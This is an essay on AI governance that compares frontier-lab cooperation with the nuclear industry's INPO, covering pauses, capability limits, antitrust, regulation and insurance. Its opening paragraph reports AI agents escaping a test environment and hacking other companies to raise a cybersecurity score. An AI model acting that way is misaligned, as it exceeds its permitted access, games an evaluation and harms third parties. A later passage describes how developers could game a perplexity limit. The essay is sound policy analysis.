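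Some recent AI failures have hurt one company rather than the whole industry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September after another escape, "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that its rivals kept going. By contrast, the utilities that founded INPO had feared that one company's accident would stop them all.

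Trout expects the whole industry to suffer from an "AI Three Mile Island", but developers may not cooperate closely until they have seen one.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relies on a different kind of pressure, which he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Amodei is an interested party, and the method works only for practices that recruits or customers can see. It may also weaken the case for mutual policing, because a developer that attracts staff and customers by being safer can gain when a rival's failure becomes public.

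### Existing cooperation and testing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum supports safety research and publishes reports on good practice. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But its founders gave it no power to inspect, grade or fine members, and a company can build frontier models without joining.

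Developers have tried a limited form of peer review. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for problems such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, and both published their results. Neither company inspected how the other trained its models or supervised its staff, whereas an INPO team examines the organisation as well as the equipment.

The US government also tests models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A voluntary framework for such reviews followed a June executive order, but the government kept it confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked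 President Trump in September to publish the framework.

Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the administration was considering giving them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

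### Inspection and trade secrets

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord's general promises. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it would give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and track how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

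An early assessment by the non-profit evaluator METR showed the difficulty. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. The public therefore learned more than it does from INPO, but still had to trust METR's judgement.

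INPO can put operators from other utilities on its inspection teams because utilities have few secrets worth stealing. An engineer from a rival AI developer could give their employer the details that Anthropic removed. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they may lack a rival's experience building frontier models. They also cannot reproduce the embarrassment a chief executive feels when getting a bad grade in front of other chief executives.

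### Proposals to slow down together

Researchers had proposed a collective pause well before 2026. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify the others, which would then pause related work. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

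On 28 July 2026, employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz reproduces most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI-driven progress. They wanted the option of slowing automated AI development, rather than an immediate slowdown, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for it.

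Amodei's November plan would have Congress set the rules, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) explains how they would work. Developers would have to assess models they use only internally as well as those they sell. The government could block a training run as well as a release, and evaluators would work inside companies, as bank examiners do in banks. An agency would also block models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this rule to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

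Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter wait is consistent with the July signatories' point that a company is at a disadvantage if it slows down alone. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

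*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. The plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their plan would give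 developers common standards, as INPO does for nuclear operators, but without INPO's inspections or the NRC's power to stop an operator.

Without a penalty, developers could be strongly tempted to break such a limit. Suppose a breach is worth $10 billion a year to a developer, and evaluators visit every six months with a 50 percent chance of detecting it each time. By the formula used earlier for INPO, the penalty would have to be at least $10 billion to remove the temptation, compared with $8 million in the nuclear example. Expulsion from an industry forum is very unlikely to cost a developer that much, but a government order to stop training might.

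### Choosing what to limit

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N pieces of text that actually come next, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers from training models with a perplexity below a certain number.

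OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in November. He accepted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's scores. He finds the measure useful for research but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers can easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, does not affect the score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's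 GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. They point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Every Z in the test would count heavily against it, so the model could stay within the limit while being far more capable than its score suggested. Pachocki had already acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies.

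INPO has an easier task because it does not need to reduce a plant to one number. It wants plants to run well, and their owners usually want that too. A capability limit requires developers to hold back the capabilities they are competing to improve, so they have more reason to get around it.

### Antitrust law

A shared limit might also be illegal. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise not to build better models limits quality much as a cartel limits output. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed, because competitors can say similar things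 in public without a deal.

Concern for safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

Other forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all, as Amodei's plan would do. Sharing information about a dangerous fault is easier to defend than agreeing on a maximum capability. Pachocki suggested that each developer adopt the common limits individually. This may help, but a court could still find an agreement if each developer's promise depended on the others' promises.

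Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what regulators would tolerate, but customers could still sue.

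### A government backstop

The US has no equivalent of the NRC for AI, but the government has already intervened in AI development. It forced Anthropic to suspend some models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

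Transformer compared three proposals in Congress, all of which would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the nuclear system. It would put government evaluators inside companies, as the NRC puts resident inspectors at plants, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in an industry where the leading developers can change within months.

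David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules or regulators that serve the companies they are meant to control. Audits and on-site evaluators would cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue, so Amodei's rules could protect Anthropic from new competitors. Capability thresholds would favour new competitors at first, because they would apply to the most advanced models. But a regulator can later come to favour a company, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

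### A mutual insurer for AI

Trout proposes that an insurer do some of the policing. It would specialise in AI catastrophes, cover the few major developers and ideally be a mutual, like the insurer of US nuclear plants. Trout thinks existing policies probably cover most everyday AI failures, such as false answers. But they almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim. Trout does not expect the new insurer to appear without a law requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

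An insurer can monitor its customers, charge careless ones more, insist on safety rules and refuse cover. A single insurer for all developers would also learn from each one's mistakes and, with no competitors, would not need to relax its rules to win business.

Sharing losses does not by itself make developers more careful. Suppose five developers own a mutual insurer equally and one causes $20 billion of damage. Each would bear $4 billion, so the other four would have a strong reason to inspect that developer. But the developer would have less reason to take care than if it bore the whole loss. The mutual would improve safety only if its inspections, conditions and premiums more than made up for that weaker incentive.

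Setting those prices would be difficult. For $20 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $20 million a year if the yearly chance of a full claim were 0.1 percent, and $1 billion if it were 5 percent. Insurers could not tell which estimate was right from ten years without a claim, because the chance of such a run would be 99 percent at the lower risk and 60 percent at the higher one.

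Even an accurate premium might not change a rich developer's behaviour. A company worth more than a trillion dollars would save only $100 million a year by cutting its risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The insurer would have more influence if it could refuse cover and the law barred uninsured developers from operating.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which treats cyber insurance as a warning for AI. In the 2010s, some insurers discovered that their ordinary policies exposed them to cyber losses. Trout acknowledges that insurers in various industries have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking instead of real precautions. A single AI insurer would have less reason to undercharge, but it would still lack data on which precautions prevent catastrophes. The nuclear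 mutual can read INPO's inspection reports, but an AI insurer would have to build its own inspection system or depend on evaluators like METR.

### Developers abroad and downloadable models

INPO could include every US nuclear operator, and those operators did not compete with foreign plants for customers. AI developers in other countries, however, can sell to the same customers as US developers. The best models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading US models. If US developers paused for longer than that and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese developers could overtake them.

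Nuclear history suggests that agreement with China would be difficult. Ding's research on US nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, as described by Hatz, found that sharing more complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Boudreaux and colleagues add that rivals are unlikely to accept rules that lock in one country's lead. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and China may see that combination as an attempt to preserve the US lead.

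Downloadable models create a further problem, because nobody can recall every copy. A regulator could stop a developer from releasing its next model, but people who already have the weights could keep using them and remove safeguards. Published weights also help oversight, since outside researchers can test the model without asking the developer for access. Technology companies defended open models in a joint letter in 2026. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it, though Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban.

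### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Many of the critics Hatz reviews object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, a narrow class of military technology. That objection matters less for a comparison with nuclear power plants, but two of the critics' other points apply to INPO.

Experts disagree about the risks of AI. In 1979 the nuclear utilities had just seen a reactor core melt and knew what they needed to prevent. AI developers have no comparable accident to learn from, so they may struggle to agree on which precautions are worth taking.

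The other is AI's wide range of uses. INPO can write detailed standards because reactors do one job. An AI model may answer medical questions for one customer and write software for another, so inspectors cannot test every situation where it might cause harm.
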